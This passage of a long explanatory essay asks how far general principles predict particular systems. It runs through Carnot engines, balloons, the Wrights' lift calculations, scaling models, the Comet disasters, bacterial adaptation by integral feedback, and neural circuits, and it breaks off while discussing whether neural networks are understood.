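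greatest possible efficiency = 1 − T<sub>c</sub>/T<sub>h</sub>

The formula for an ideal engine's efficiency gives 1 − 300/450, or one third, for a furnace at 450 K (177°C) and a condenser at 300 K (27°C). Carnot did not have this formula, but his figures for steam already showed that the same heat does more work when it falls one degree at a lower temperature. He calculated 1.112 units of work for a fall from 100°C to 99°C, and 1.212 for a one-degree fall at about 78°C. By the later formula, too, an ideal engine turns 13% of its heat into work when the heat falls from 100°C to 50°C, and 15% when it falls from 50°C to 0°C.

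An engineer who knows the two temperatures an engine works between still can't tell how efficient that engine is. Carnot estimated that the best engines of his day, which drained the tin and copper mines of Cornwall, got about a twentieth of the work that their coal could in theory provide. An old engine at Chaillot got a ninth as much. His theory explained part of the waste, because burning coal could provide a temperature drop of over 1,000 degrees and the engines used only about 120. But using more of that drop meant higher pressures. Boilers already burst often at the pressures in use, and engineers couldn't use Carnot's limit to predict when a particular one would.

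Carnot's limit also leaves out how fast the engine works. Heat flows from the furnace into the gas only if the gas is cooler, and the smaller the difference, the slower the flow. An engine that reached the limit would run infinitely slowly and produce no power. Carnot thought saving fuel should often come second to safety, durability or a low price.

### The Montgolfiers' gas

Balloons flew before their inventors understood what lifted them. In early June 1783, the brothers Joseph and Étienne Montgolfier lit a fire under a large bag of paper-backed cloth at Annonay in southern France, and it rose high into the air. According to Wonders of World Aviation, people believed for several years that such fires gave off an unknown gas that was unusually good at lifting. They called it "Montgolfier's gas" until 1785, when the physicist Horace-Bénédict de Saussure showed that the lift came from ordinary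 air thinned by heat.

The mistake led the brothers to add spoiled meat and old shoes to their fires because these seemed to make the balloons fly better, according to Guinness World Records' *How did burning shoes and flying sheep*.

How mistaken they were is open to dispute. Saclolo and Tou, in *Things Certain and Uncertain* (2023), think the brothers did understand that air becomes lighter when it is heated, and quote a calculation that the *Journal de Paris* attributed to Montgolfier in 1783:

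| | Pounds |
|---|---|
| Air that the balloon displaced | 2,156 |
| Gas inside | −1,078 |
| The balloon itself | −500 |
| Upward force | 578 |

This is Archimedes' principle, and it holds for any light gas. So the calculation shows that Montgolfier understood why a light balloon rises, but not what he thought was in it. His figure for the weight of the gas is exactly half the weight of the displaced air. Air at the same pressure has half its normal density only if its absolute temperature doubles, which on a mild day means heating it to about 300°C, hot enough to set the paper alight. The figure was probably a guess, and it fits the idea of a special gas at least as well as hot air.

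In Paris, the lecturer and experimenter Jacques Charles made a different mistake. Distillations' *Artificial Clouds and Inflammable Air* reports that he heard about the Montgolfiers' flight and assumed they had used hydrogen, the only lighter-than-air gas then known. He poured acid over iron filings to make a huge quantity of it, and on 27 August he launched the first hydrogen balloon. He was wrong about how the Montgolfiers' balloon worked, but the general principle was sound, so his own balloon flew too. In December he and a colleague flew for two hours.

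The difference between the two gases did matter in other ways. A hot-air balloon sinks as it cools, whereas hydrogen still lifts when cold, but hydrogen also burns. In 1785 Jean-François Pilâtre de Rozier, who had been on the first untethered flight with people aboard, tried to cross the Channel with a hydrogen balloon and a hot-air balloon joined together. According to Distillations, when people warned him, he said the fire was far enough from the gas. The craft caught fire soon after take-off and crashed, killing him and his passenger. Archimedes' principle applied to both balloons, but it could not be used to work out how far the fire needed to be from the hydrogen.

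### The Wrights' borrowed number

Wilbur and Orville Wright had more theory to work with than the Montgolfiers, though some of it was wrong. They also learned from birds. In 1900 Wilbur wrote that buzzards seemed to recover their balance after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers built gliders whose wings the pilot could twist in the same way. Orville later played down how much birds had taught them. He compared learning to fly from a bird to learning a trick from a magician, because in both cases people notice the important movements only once they know what to look for.

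The basic layout of their machines didn't come from birds. Birds flap the same wings to hold themselves up and to drive themselves forward. In 1809 the English engineer George Cayley had proposed separating these jobs, so that a fixed wing would provide the lift while an engine pushed it through the air. From Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made some 2,000 glides, the Wrights took a table of measurements and a formula:

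lift = *k* × wing area × speed² × lift coefficient

Here *k* is the pressure coefficient, the force in pounds on each square foot of a flat plate facing a one-mile-an-hour wind. The lift coefficient is the ratio of a wing's lift to the force on such a plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the wind.

Engineers used 0.005 for *k*. They called it Smeaton's coefficient after John Smeaton, who published a paper on water mills and windmills in 1759. But the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Smeaton's Coefficient* points out that others derived the number from his work.

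The Wrights designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a wind of 15 miles an hour. According to NASA, it produced only about a third of the lift they had predicted. The brothers began to suspect both *k* and Lilienthal's lift coefficients. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter of 6 October 1901, Wilbur saw no good reason to use a value of *k* above 0.0033. Samuel Langley, the Weather Bureau and the English meteorologist W. H. Dines had all measured values close to that. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326, so a better number was already in print while people were still designing with the old one.

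This correction explains only about half of the shortfall. Replacing 0.005 with 0.0033 lowers the predicted lift from 250 pounds to 165, but the actual lift was a third of 250, or about 83 pounds. The rest of the error had to come from the lift coefficient. To test Lilienthal's table, the brothers mounted a small curved wing and a flat plate on a freely turning bicycle wheel, positioned so that the forces would balance if the figures were right. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, the wheel turned, so the brothers knew that something was wrong but not which number.

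They then built a wind tunnel. One of its balances compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on flat plates in the same wind, so they could find lift coefficients without knowing *k* or the wind's exact speed. According to *The 1901 Wright Wind Tunnel*, they made preliminary tests on over 200 wing shapes and studied 57 closely. *Kitty Hawk in a Box* recounts that by mid-December they were surprised to find Lilienthal's table largely correct. But the table described the wing shape Lilienthal had measured, and the 1901 glider's wings were flatter and stubbier. For 1902 the brothers built a glider with much longer, narrower wings, and it performed close to their predictions.

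The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. Mathematicians were only then beginning to work out why a wing produces as much lift as it does, and the Wrights did not use their results. The brothers' understanding consisted of a formula, a corrected constant and a table of measurements, which was enough to design a wing if it resembled one they had tested.

### What a small model can predict

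The Wrights' model wings were a few inches long, and their 1903 aeroplane was 40 feet across. A small model doesn't always behave like a large machine. Engineers use dimensional analysis to work out when it will. It starts from the fact that laws of nature don't depend on whether we measure in feet or metres. We can therefore rewrite any such law as a relation between pure numbers, in which all the units cancel.

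Take the drag *D* on a body of a given shape that moves steadily through air or water. It depends on the body's length *L* and speed *V*, on the density *ρ* of the fluid, and on its viscosity *μ*, which measures how strongly the fluid resists when one layer slides over another. These five quantities involve three basic units, for mass, length and time. A theorem that the American physicist Edgar Buckingham popularised in 1914 says that 5 − 3 = 2 pure numbers are then enough. One possible pair is *D*/(*ρV*²*L*²) and the Reynolds number:

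Re = *ρVL*/*μ*

The first number can depend only on the second, so

*D* = *ρV*²*L*² × *f*(Re)

Here *f* is a function that depends on the body's shape. Calculating it requires solving the equations for the flow, which is usually very hard. But if a model has the same shape and Reynolds number as the full-size machine, *f* has the same value for both, and we can cancel it without knowing what it is.

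The number is named after Osborne Reynolds, who in 1883 released dye into water flowing through glass pipes. At low speeds the dye formed a straight thread, and at higher speeds it broke up into eddies. Reynolds found that the change depended on this combination of quantities, so a narrow pipe with fast flow could behave like a wide one with slow flow.

Suppose an engineer wants to know the drag on a 60-metre airship flying at 5 metres a second. Air is much less viscous than water, but its density is lower by an even larger factor, so the ratio *μ*/*ρ* is about 15 times larger for air. A model one fifteenth as long, towed through water at the same speed, therefore has the same Reynolds number.

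| | Airship in air | Model in water |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 60 m | 4 m |
| Speed | 5 m/s | 5 m/s |
| *μ*/*ρ* | 0.000015 m²/s | 0.000001 m²/s |
| Reynolds number | 20 million | 20 million |
| Density | 1.2 kg/m³ | 1,000 kg/m³ |

Since the speeds are equal, the ratio of the drags is

(1.2 × 60²) / (1,000 × 4²) = 0.27

If the engineer measures a drag of 250 newtons on the model, the drag on the airship will be about 68 newtons. Few people would have guessed that the small model has more drag than the airship.

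This works only if the engineer has listed all the quantities that matter, and dimensional analysis can't supply the list. The model has to be deep under water, for example, because a body near the surface makes waves, and then gravity matters too. Ship designers have to account for these waves. A model one twenty-fifth as long as a ship has to move at a fifth of the ship's speed to reproduce its waves, but at 25 times the ship's speed to match its Reynolds number in the same water. In the 1870s William Froude dealt with this conflict by matching the waves and using tests on towed planks to estimate the friction separately.

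The Wrights' tests did not match the Reynolds number either, which was roughly 20,000 for a model wing an inch from front to back and nearly two million for the aeroplane. Their lift figures still applied to the aeroplane well enough to be useful. But early tunnel tests like these made thin wings look better than thick ones, and most designers kept building thin ones until the First World War.

### Polanyi's machines and Durand's propellers

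In all of these calculations, the engineer already knows what the machine is for. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that we could never learn this from physics and chemistry. He called the way a machine's parts combine to achieve its purpose its operational principle. If scientists who had never heard of clocks mapped every atom in one, Polanyi held, they could not tell from their map that it was a machine or how it worked, because physics has no concept of telling the time. Similarly, an inventor seeking a patent tries to claim every device that works in a certain way, whatever its materials, and a description of the atoms in one device would not cover the others.

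With a complete map of the clock, the scientists could calculate that the pendulum swings at a steady rate and that each swing lets a toothed wheel advance by one tooth. They might well guess the rest, so Polanyi went too far in saying that they could not learn how the clock worked. His argument is stronger about purpose. The clock also ticks, casts a shadow and slowly wears out, and nothing in physics singles out the turning of the hands as what the clock is *for*. Marr similarly insisted that a description of transistors would not explain why a cash register adds.

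Polanyi added that physics and chemistry determine the conditions under which a machine can succeed and explain why it breaks down. If a clock stops because its spring has snapped, the operational principle of clocks doesn't cover that failure.

In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, used Polanyi's term "operational principle" for Cayley's separation of lift from propulsion in the aeroplane. Everyone who designed an aeroplane after the Wrights could take this principle for granted, but they could not derive the shapes of the parts from it. Vincenti's best example of how engineers worked out those shapes is a series of propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley ran at Stanford from 1916 to 1926.

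A propeller blade is in effect a small wing that travels in a circle. Existing theories explained roughly how a propeller worked but could not predict its performance accurately enough for a designer to choose between two shapes. Durand and Lesley relied on experiments instead. They picked out five features of a propeller's shape, including blade width and pitch (how far the propeller would advance in one turn if it cut through the air like a screw through wood). For their first report, they made 48 wooden models, each three feet across, that combined these features in different ways, and measured each one's thrust and power in a wind tunnel.

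Vincenti calls this method parameter variation, and he traces it back to Smeaton's experiments on mills. Researchers who train neural networks use it as well. It would have been hopelessly slow if Durand and Lesley had needed to test every size of propeller at every speed. Dimensional analysis spared them most of that work. As long as viscosity and the compression of the air have little effect, the efficiency of a given shape depends only on

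*V*/(*nD*)

where *V* is the speed of the air, *n* is the number of turns per second and *D* is now the propeller's diameter. A nine-foot propeller that makes 25 turns a second on an aeroplane flying at 150 feet a second has a ratio of 150/(25 × 9), or 0.67. A three-foot model that turns equally fast in a wind of 50 feet a second has the same ratio. It therefore has the same efficiency, and its thrust is 1/81 of the full-size propeller's, because at a given ratio thrust grows as *n*²*D*⁴. One curve for each shape could thus serve designers of aeroplanes of many sizes and speeds. Durand and Lesley later compared their results with measurements on full-size propellers in flight, because they could not simply assume that the small effects they had ignored were harmless.

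Vincenti argues that the tests made up for the lack of a theory good enough to design with. Durand and Lesley still needed theory to know which features to vary and how to scale the results. Designers could not rely on the resulting curves for propellers well outside the range of shapes tested.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at a much higher pressure than the air outside, and each flight stretched the metal skin and let it relax. Engineers already knew about metal fatigue, in which repeated loads slowly grow a crack in a part, even when each load is far too small to break it. De Havilland had also tested a section of the cabin, which lasted for about 18,000 pressure cycles, a number no Comet would come near for years.

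On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the island of Elba after about 1,290 pressurised flights. Investigators did not know why. They considered fire, engine and control failures, and wing fatigue, and de Havilland made dozens of changes to address every cause anyone had thought likely. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a second Comet broke up near Naples, after about 900 flights.

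Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of its cabin to imitate repeated flights. The aircraft had already made about 1,230 pressurised flights. After the equivalent of about 1,830 more, the cabin split open from a fatigue crack at the corner of a window-like opening. The engineers estimated that the stress close to such corners reached about 70% of what the metal could bear, whereas de Havilland had calculated well under half. Further wreckage that the navy recovered from the seabed off Elba showed signs of fatigue at the corner of an opening in the cabin roof.

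De Havilland's own test section had lasted so much longer because the company had used it to check the cabin's strength before starting the fatigue test. For that check, engineers pumped the section up to twice the normal pressure, which was never done to the airliners in service. This permanently stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, leaving it slightly squeezed when the pressure came off, which slowed the growth of cracks.

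## What do biology's general principles say about a particular organism?

Nobody has drawings of every part of a living thing, as de Havilland had for the Comet airliner, and biologists found some of their most important principles when they knew almost nothing about the parts. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin argued that if organisms vary, pass on their differences and leave more or fewer offspring because of them, then helpful features will spread. He did not know how inheritance worked, and the theory he later proposed was wrong. For his argument, he could assume that offspring resemble their parents, whatever the reason. But how inheritance worked did matter in one respect, because if parents' traits blended like paint, as many people assumed, a useful new trait would be diluted within a few generations.

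Gregor Mendel's experiments with peas showed that traits need not blend. He crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkle-seeded ones, and all the offspring had round seeds. When these plants fertilised themselves, they produced 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel proposed in 1866 that each plant carries two hereditary elements for a trait and passes on one of them at random. A quarter of the seeds then receive two "wrinkled" elements, and only those seeds wrinkle.

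Mendel did not know what the elements were made of. Strong evidence that genes consist of DNA came in 1944, and biologists found out only in 1990 what makes his peas wrinkle. About 800 extra letters of DNA interrupt a gene for an enzyme that helps make starch. As a result, the seeds hold more sugar and water, and they shrivel when they dry. Nobody could have worked this out from the ratio, because many other pairs of traits, such as yellow and green seeds, show the same ratio.

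### Integral feedback

Many organisms keep some quantity steady while conditions change. Araujo and Liotta (2018), in *The topological requirements for robust perfect adaptation in networks of any size*, give the example of calcium in a mammal's blood, which stays within tight limits even when the mother is producing milk. Engineers use a method called integral feedback to get the same result in machines. A simple version has two equations:

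*y* = *g*·*u* − *z*

d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*y* − 1)

Here *u* is an outside influence, *y* is the output that has to stay at 1, and the gain *g* is how strongly the influence affects the output. The correction *z* works against the influence. According to the second equation, *z* rises while the output is above 1 and falls while it is below 1. It is therefore a running total of past errors, called an integral.

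The correction stops changing only when *y* is exactly 1. To see that the output actually gets there, suppose that *u* and *g* stay constant. Then only *z* can change *y*, so

d*y*/d*t* = −d*z*/d*t* = −*k*(*y* − 1)

The gap between *y* and 1 shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. After a time *t*, it is e<sup>−*kt*</sup> times its initial size, so it approaches zero for any positive *k*, whatever the values of *u* and *g*.

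Suppose *g* is 2 and *u* is 3. The system rests with *z* at 5, since 2 × 3 − 5 = 1. If *u* suddenly rises to 10, the output jumps to 20 − 5 = 15. The correction *z* then climbs from 5 to 19, and the output returns to 1. If *k* is 0.1 per minute, the gap between the output and 1 halves about every seven minutes.

A correction that keeps no running total does worse. If *z* were always nine times the present output, *y* would equal *g*·*u*/10, so it would settle at 0.6 when *u* is 3 and at 2 when *u* is 10. Any change in the gain would also shift it.

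With integral feedback, the gain *g* is conditionally irrelevant to the final output, but it still affects how far the output jumps when the input changes. An observer who saw the output only at rest could not learn *g*, but one who saw it jump by 14 when the input rose by 7 could calculate that *g* is 2.

The guarantee holds only if the correction can grow large enough and the running total does not leak away. In the example, if the correction cannot go above 12, the output gets stuck at 8. If *z* drains at a rate of 0.01*kz*, the output settles at 1.05 when *u* is 3 and at 1.19 when *u* is 10.

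### How a bacterium adapts

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that leave it facing in a random new direction. It is too small to compare the amount of food at its two ends, so it compares the present with the recent past. When conditions improve, it tumbles less often and so travels further in good directions. If the food then stays at the higher level, the bacterium returns to its old rate of tumbling within minutes and can detect the next rise. This works over a more than 100,000-fold range of concentrations, according to *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* (chemotaxis is movement guided by chemicals), a chapter of the online textbook biocircuits.

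The bacterium senses food with receptors that switch between an active and an inactive state. Active receptors set off a chain of reactions that makes the bacterium tumble, and food makes them less active. The enzyme CheR slowly attaches chemical tags called methyl groups, which make the receptors more active again, while another enzyme, CheB, removes the tags. The puzzle was why the bacterium adds exactly enough tags to cancel the effect of the food. Earlier models achieved this only with precisely chosen reaction rates, so a slight change in the amount of one enzyme would have made the cancellation inexact.

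Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no such tuning. They assumed that CheB removes tags only from active receptors. In the simplest version of their model, CheR also works at full speed all the time, so that

rate of change of tags = *R* − *B* × *A*/(*K* + *A*)

where *A* is the activity of the receptors, *R* and *B* are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and *K* is a constant. The number of tags settles only when *A* = *KR*/(*B* − *R*). The amount of food doesn't appear in this formula. If *K* and *R* are 1 and *B* is 3, the activity always returns to 0.5. A cell with half as much CheR again would return to 1 instead. It would tumble more often, but it would adapt just as exactly.

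Barkai and Leibler then simulated a fuller model and made 6,157 altered versions by changing its parameters at random. When they raised or lowered every parameter by a factor of two, over 80% of the versions still came within about 15% of perfect adaptation. The versions' adaptation times varied widely.

Uri Alon and colleagues tested the idea on living bacteria in 1999. They engineered *E. coli* so that they could set the amount of CheR, then added a large dose of an attractive chemical and filmed the cells. The figures below come from biocircuits and were read off the team's graphs. Precision is the tumbling rate without the chemical divided by the rate after the cells have adapted to it, so perfect adaptation gives a precision of 1.

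| CheR (normal = 1) | Tumbles per second | Minutes to recover halfway | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.19 | 22 | 1.13 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.82 |
| 3.3 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.99 |
| 5.7 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.98 |

The tumbling rate more than tripled and the recovery time fell by a factor of more than 20, but the precision showed no trend beyond experimental error.

The team also tested a popular explanation of exact adaptation. Active receptors attach phosphate to CheB, which makes it remove tags faster, and many biologists thought this feedback loop made adaptation exact. But bacteria whose CheB lacked the part that takes up the phosphate still adapted exactly. The biologists were right that the cell uses feedback, but the mutant showed that they had identified the wrong reaction as its source.

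In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) showed that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback. The methyl tags keep the running total, as *z* does in the equations above. They also argued that a system needs some form of integral feedback to adapt perfectly despite changes in its parts. If they are right, a biologist who sees a cell adapt this way can infer that it uses integral feedback without examining its insides, but cannot infer which molecules carry it out.

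Those molecules can play quite different roles in another bacterium, *Bacillus subtilis*, which searches for food in nearly the same way as *E. coli* and uses many of the same proteins. In both species, a protein called CheY carries the signal from the receptors to the motors that turn the cell's tails. *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Rao, Kirby and Arkin, 2004) points out that *E. coli* without CheY only runs, while *B. subtilis* without it only tumbles. Food turns the signal down in *E. coli* and up in *B. subtilis*, but the motors also respond to the signal in opposite ways, so the two differences cancel. The genes for two other proteins, CheR and CheB, even work when biologists move them from one species to the other. Rao and colleagues concluded from their models that evolution had preserved the control strategy while changing the connections between the proteins. However,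 they inferred several of the connections in *B. subtilis* from mutants and did not measure them directly.

Even *E. coli* doesn't always adapt exactly. Each receptor has only four or five sites for methyl groups, so the correction has an upper limit. In *Imprecision of Adaptation in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*, Neumann, Vladimirov and colleagues (2014) found that adaptation became less precise as they raised the concentration of attractants, probably because the methyl sites were filling up. Precision fell more for most of the chemicals they tried than for aspartate, the one in Alon's main experiment. In simulations, moderate imprecision hardly slowed the bacteria as they moved towards food, though they gathered less tightly where it was most concentrated.

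Neumann and colleagues suggest that the failure may even help the bacterium. Adaptation is especially poor at high concentrations of the amino acids serine and cysteine, which slow the bacterium's growth. A cell that stops moving toward higher concentrations avoids this harm.

Individual cells also differ. Alon's team averaged over hundreds of bacteria at a time. *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network* measured normal cells one by one and found that the standard deviation of their precision was 40% of the mean. The paper suggests that this is because cells contain different proportions of the various receptors. The principle describes the average cell well, but finding out how precisely a particular cell adapts requires measuring that cell.

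### Which networks can adapt

Biologists have tried to list all the ways to build integral feedback. Three proteins can affect one another and themselves through nine links, each activating, repressing or absent, which makes 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, possible networks. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes how Wenzhe Ma and colleagues searched these networks in 2009. They tried 10,000 sets of parameters on each candidate, over 160 million simulations in all, and found only 395 networks that adapted robustly. All 395 either had a suitable feedback loop or sent the signal to the output along two opposing paths.

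Such a search soon becomes impossible for larger networks, so Araujo and Liotta used algebra instead. They proved that every network capable of robust perfect adaptation, however large, breaks down into two kinds of module. One kind uses feedback, as *E. coli* does. In the other, the signal splits into parallel paths whose effects cancel. Suppose that a protein *D* rises in proportion to the input. It speeds up the production of the output *C*, but it also slowly raises the level of another protein, *B*, that destroys *C*:

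d*C*/d*t* = *D* − *B*·*C*

If *B* always settles at half of *D*, then *C* always settles at 2. When *D* doubles, *C* rises at first because *B* has not yet doubled, then falls back to 2. Araujo and Liotta show that this arrangement also computes an integral, although the output never feeds back to the input.

With their theorem, biologists know what to look for, but finding it can still be hard. An engineer can give a machine a separate sensor and controller, but in a cell, as Araujo and Liotta note, the molecules that carry the signal also have to control it. Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to identify how a cell adapts. In one of their examples, the same 12 molecules with the same connections can adapt in two different ways, depending on the speed of certain reactions.

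### Different circuits with the same rhythm

Neuroscientists have used the stomachs of crabs and lobsters to study how a neural circuit's behaviour relates to its parts. About 30 neurons there control the muscles that grind and filter food. Some of them produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in turn, about once a second.

In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections through which neurons affect each other. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse, which made 20,250,000 circuits. About 450,000 of these, or 2%, produced a rhythm within the range recorded in real lobsters. Two of those circuits could produce almost identical rhythms even though the strengths of their synapses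 and the electrical properties of their neurons were very different.

Marder (2018) reports in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* that real animals vary too, with many of the important properties of these circuits differing two- to six-fold between individuals. She concludes that each animal has found its own solution, which may also change during its life.

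So a healthy rhythm is evidence about the circuit that produces it, since it ruled out 98% of the candidates in Prinz's simulation. But 450,000 candidates remained, and better recordings of the same rhythm may not narrow the choice much. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* selected simulated circuits whose rhythms also had closely matching timing, and seven of the 15 parameters still ranged over more than 94% of their allowed values.

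A circuit built from the average measurements of many animals may not work. Suppose that a rhythm is normal only when the strengths of two currents multiply to 12. An animal with strengths of 2 and 6 is healthy, and so is one with 6 and 2, but their averages, 4 and 4, multiply to 16. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues found this kind of failure in a model neuron in 2002. They averaged the properties of many versions that fired in the same pattern, and the average version fired in a different pattern.

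Disturbing a circuit can bring out differences that don't show in its normal rhythm. Marder's group exposed crabs' circuits to changes in temperature, acidity and potassium. All the circuits coped well with large changes, but under extreme ones they "crashed", and the crashes revealed underlying differences between them. These differences matter for predicting which crab will survive a hot day, and observing healthy crabs in cool water would not be enough to detect them.

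### The worm's wiring diagram and the human genome

If an organism's behaviour does not reveal its parts, a biologist could examine the parts directly. John White and colleagues did this for *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long. They cut worms into thousands of thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre from slice to slice. In 1986 they published a nearly complete wiring diagram, with 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical synapses.

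Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the diagram, along with experiments in which they killed chosen neurons with a laser, to work out the circuit that makes the worm back away from a touch on the head. The diagram alone wasn't enough, because electron microscope images don't show how strong most connections are or whether one neuron excites or quiets another. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells with which they have no synapse.

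Francesco Randi and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how much this matters. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals differed from the predictions of models based on the wiring, partly because of the drifting chemicals. The measured responses were also better than the wiring for predicting what the neurons did without stimulation.

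The human genome is a much longer parts list, and the Human Genome Project had read almost all of its three billion letters by 2003. But barely 2% of those letters are in genes that code for proteins, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026). Much of the rest may help determine when each cell uses which gene, and biologists still understand this control poorly.

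Enhancers are stretches of DNA where proteins gather to switch a gene on. Humans have about 20,000 genes but hundreds of thousands of enhancers, perhaps millions. The geneticist Wendy Bickmore told Quanta that it was embarrassing not to know where they all are, let alone what they do. One enhancer may affect several genes, and some sit millions of DNA letters away from the gene they control. Cells bring distant enhancers close to their genes by pulling the DNA into loops, which change from moment to moment and differ even between two skin cells.

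Biologists learned the principles of gene control mostly from bacteria, where a single signal can switch a gene on or off. In humans, many signals usually have to combine, and the same protein may switch a gene on in one kind of cell and off in another. A principle that holds for bacteria therefore may not hold for humans.

AI models such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome predict the effects of a change in DNA without anyone having to trace these steps. Bickmore expects them to be useful, but she says they lack data on the body's many cell types and how those cells change during development. She is optimistic that people can understand the genome, because researchers now largely agree on a framework even where they don't know the details. So a researcher can know what kinds of process control genes without knowing what controls a given gene in a given cell.

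### Lazebnik's radio

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik thought his colleagues were too confident that identifying more of a cell's parts would lead them to understand it. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), he imagined them trying to repair a transistor radio with the methods they use on cells.

Biologists would begin by buying many identical working radios, taking them apart and sorting the pieces by colour and shape. Then they would remove one piece at a time and listen. If the music stopped when they took out a certain wire, they would name the wire and call it a vital component. Another laboratory might show that the aerial it leads to is more important. A third would discover a different aerial that matters just as much, and the laboratories would argue over which aerial was the important one until someone found the switch between FM and AM. The biologists would end up with a catalogue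 of every part and a diagram full of arrows.

Lazebnik allowed that biologists might fix a radio with a burnt-out part, because they could see the damage and replace the part. They would struggle if several parts were out of adjustment, since each would look normal. An engineer could find the fault because engineers describe circuits in a standard, quantitative language. They can work out from a circuit diagram what the voltage at each point should be and then check it.

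Lazebnik's comparison is fair to a laboratory that only removes parts and lists the results. Two neuroscientists later tried such methods on a simulated microprocessor. The comparison is less fair to biology as a whole. The experiments on *E. coli* worked much as he recommended, with equations that predicted which measurements would change and which would stay the same. But because people designed the radio, its engineers know in advance what it is for and which components to expect inside. Barkai and Leibler could write useful equations only because earlier biologists had spent decades identifying the proteins, often by deleting genes one at a time.

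### Do design principles explain or only classify?

Systems biologists call general relations like integral feedback "design principles", and philosophers disagree about how much these principles explain. Sara Green (2015) defends them in *Revisiting Generality in Biology*. On her account, a design principle relates a structure to a function under stated constraints. Researchers work out which structures could perform the function, and this divides the possibilities into types. They understand a particular organism better when they can place it in one of these types.

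A sceptic could reply that this only classifies the organism. Calling a cell "an integral controller" puts it in the same class as a cruise control but doesn't identify any of its molecules. Using the label to explain why the cell adapts would also be circular if the only evidence for the label were that the cell adapts. Philosophers who think biologists explain by describing mechanisms would want to know which part of the cell keeps the running total.

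The principle both classifies *E. coli*'s system and explains why the bacteria still adapted exactly when Alon's team gave them almost six times the normal amount of CheR. The model also predicted that their tumbling rate would change. A list of the molecules would not have explained either result without an account of how the reaction rates depend on each other. But the principle doesn't explain why *E. coli* without CheY can only run. Explaining that requires knowing whether the signal makes this species run or tumble. Green's account is consistent with both points, since she does not claim that a general type replaces the specific model.

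The word "design" can be misleading. Natural selection keeps whatever works well enough at the time and modifies what is already there, so organisms have features that an engineer would not choose. The nerve that controls most of the muscles of the voice box leaves the brain, runs down into the chest, loops around a large artery and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe the detour is several metres long. The nerve took a direct route in our fishlike ancestors, and it lengthened as necks grew longer and the heart moved down. Someone who assumed that nerves take the shortest route would look for this one in the wrong place.

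Bickmore said of the human genome, "I wouldn't have designed it this way if I was God". Some of its complexity comes from virus-like stretches of DNA that copied themselves throughout it, which cells then had to control. But apparent clutter may also be useful. Bickmore suspects that animals with many cell types needed more enhancers than would fit beside their genes, and that this led to the distant enhancers and loops.

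Selection can even produce exceptions to Mendel's rule that a parent passes on each of its two elements equally often. Some wild mice carry a stretch of DNA called the *t* haplotype. A male with one copy often passes it to over 90% of his offspring, because it makes the sperm that lack it swim badly. The haplotype spreads even though many mice with two copies die before birth and the surviving males are sterile. Most genes in the same mouse still follow Mendel's rule, so to find out whether a particular male carries the haplotype, a breeder has to test his DNA or count how many of his pups inherit it.

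## If we know how a neural network was trained, do we know how it works?

Unlike biologists, who had to discover how heredity and development work, the builders of a neural network know how it was produced because they chose the training recipe. Alan Turing expected that they would still know little about the result. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and hoped that the mechanism would be simple enough to program.

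Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but could still predict its behaviour to some extent. He thought this ignorance would be greatest late in the education of a machine whose starting design was already well tried, so knowing the design well would not remove it. In ordinary computing, by contrast, people aim for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

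### The case that we already understand networks

*Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* (Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel, 2026) argues that experts do understand neural networks and that it is inappropriate, or even malicious, to say otherwise. Guest and colleagues reason that people know the mechanism because they designed and built the networks. People also know, on this view, what each network is for and which outputs it should give for which inputs. Guest and colleagues add that every computational system, from a pendulum to a database, sometimes behaves in ways that nobody can predict or control. They think people who sell AI make it sound mysterious to help sell it.

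Guest and colleagues are right that we can understand something without being able to predict it in detail, as chemists understand fire. A neural network poses a different problem. Anyone who has its weights can calculate its output for any input, but they usually can't say what procedure the arithmetic carries out. The usual reply to Guest and colleagues is therefore that people know the task and the arithmetic but not the algorithm in between, which Marr treated as a separate level of description.

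Guest and colleagues ask why someone who understands one unit of a network should not also understand thousands of them. A single unit does much the same calculation as logistic regression, a standard and well-understood statistical method. But even two or three units can do things that one cannot, and in more than one way.

### Two networks with the same answers

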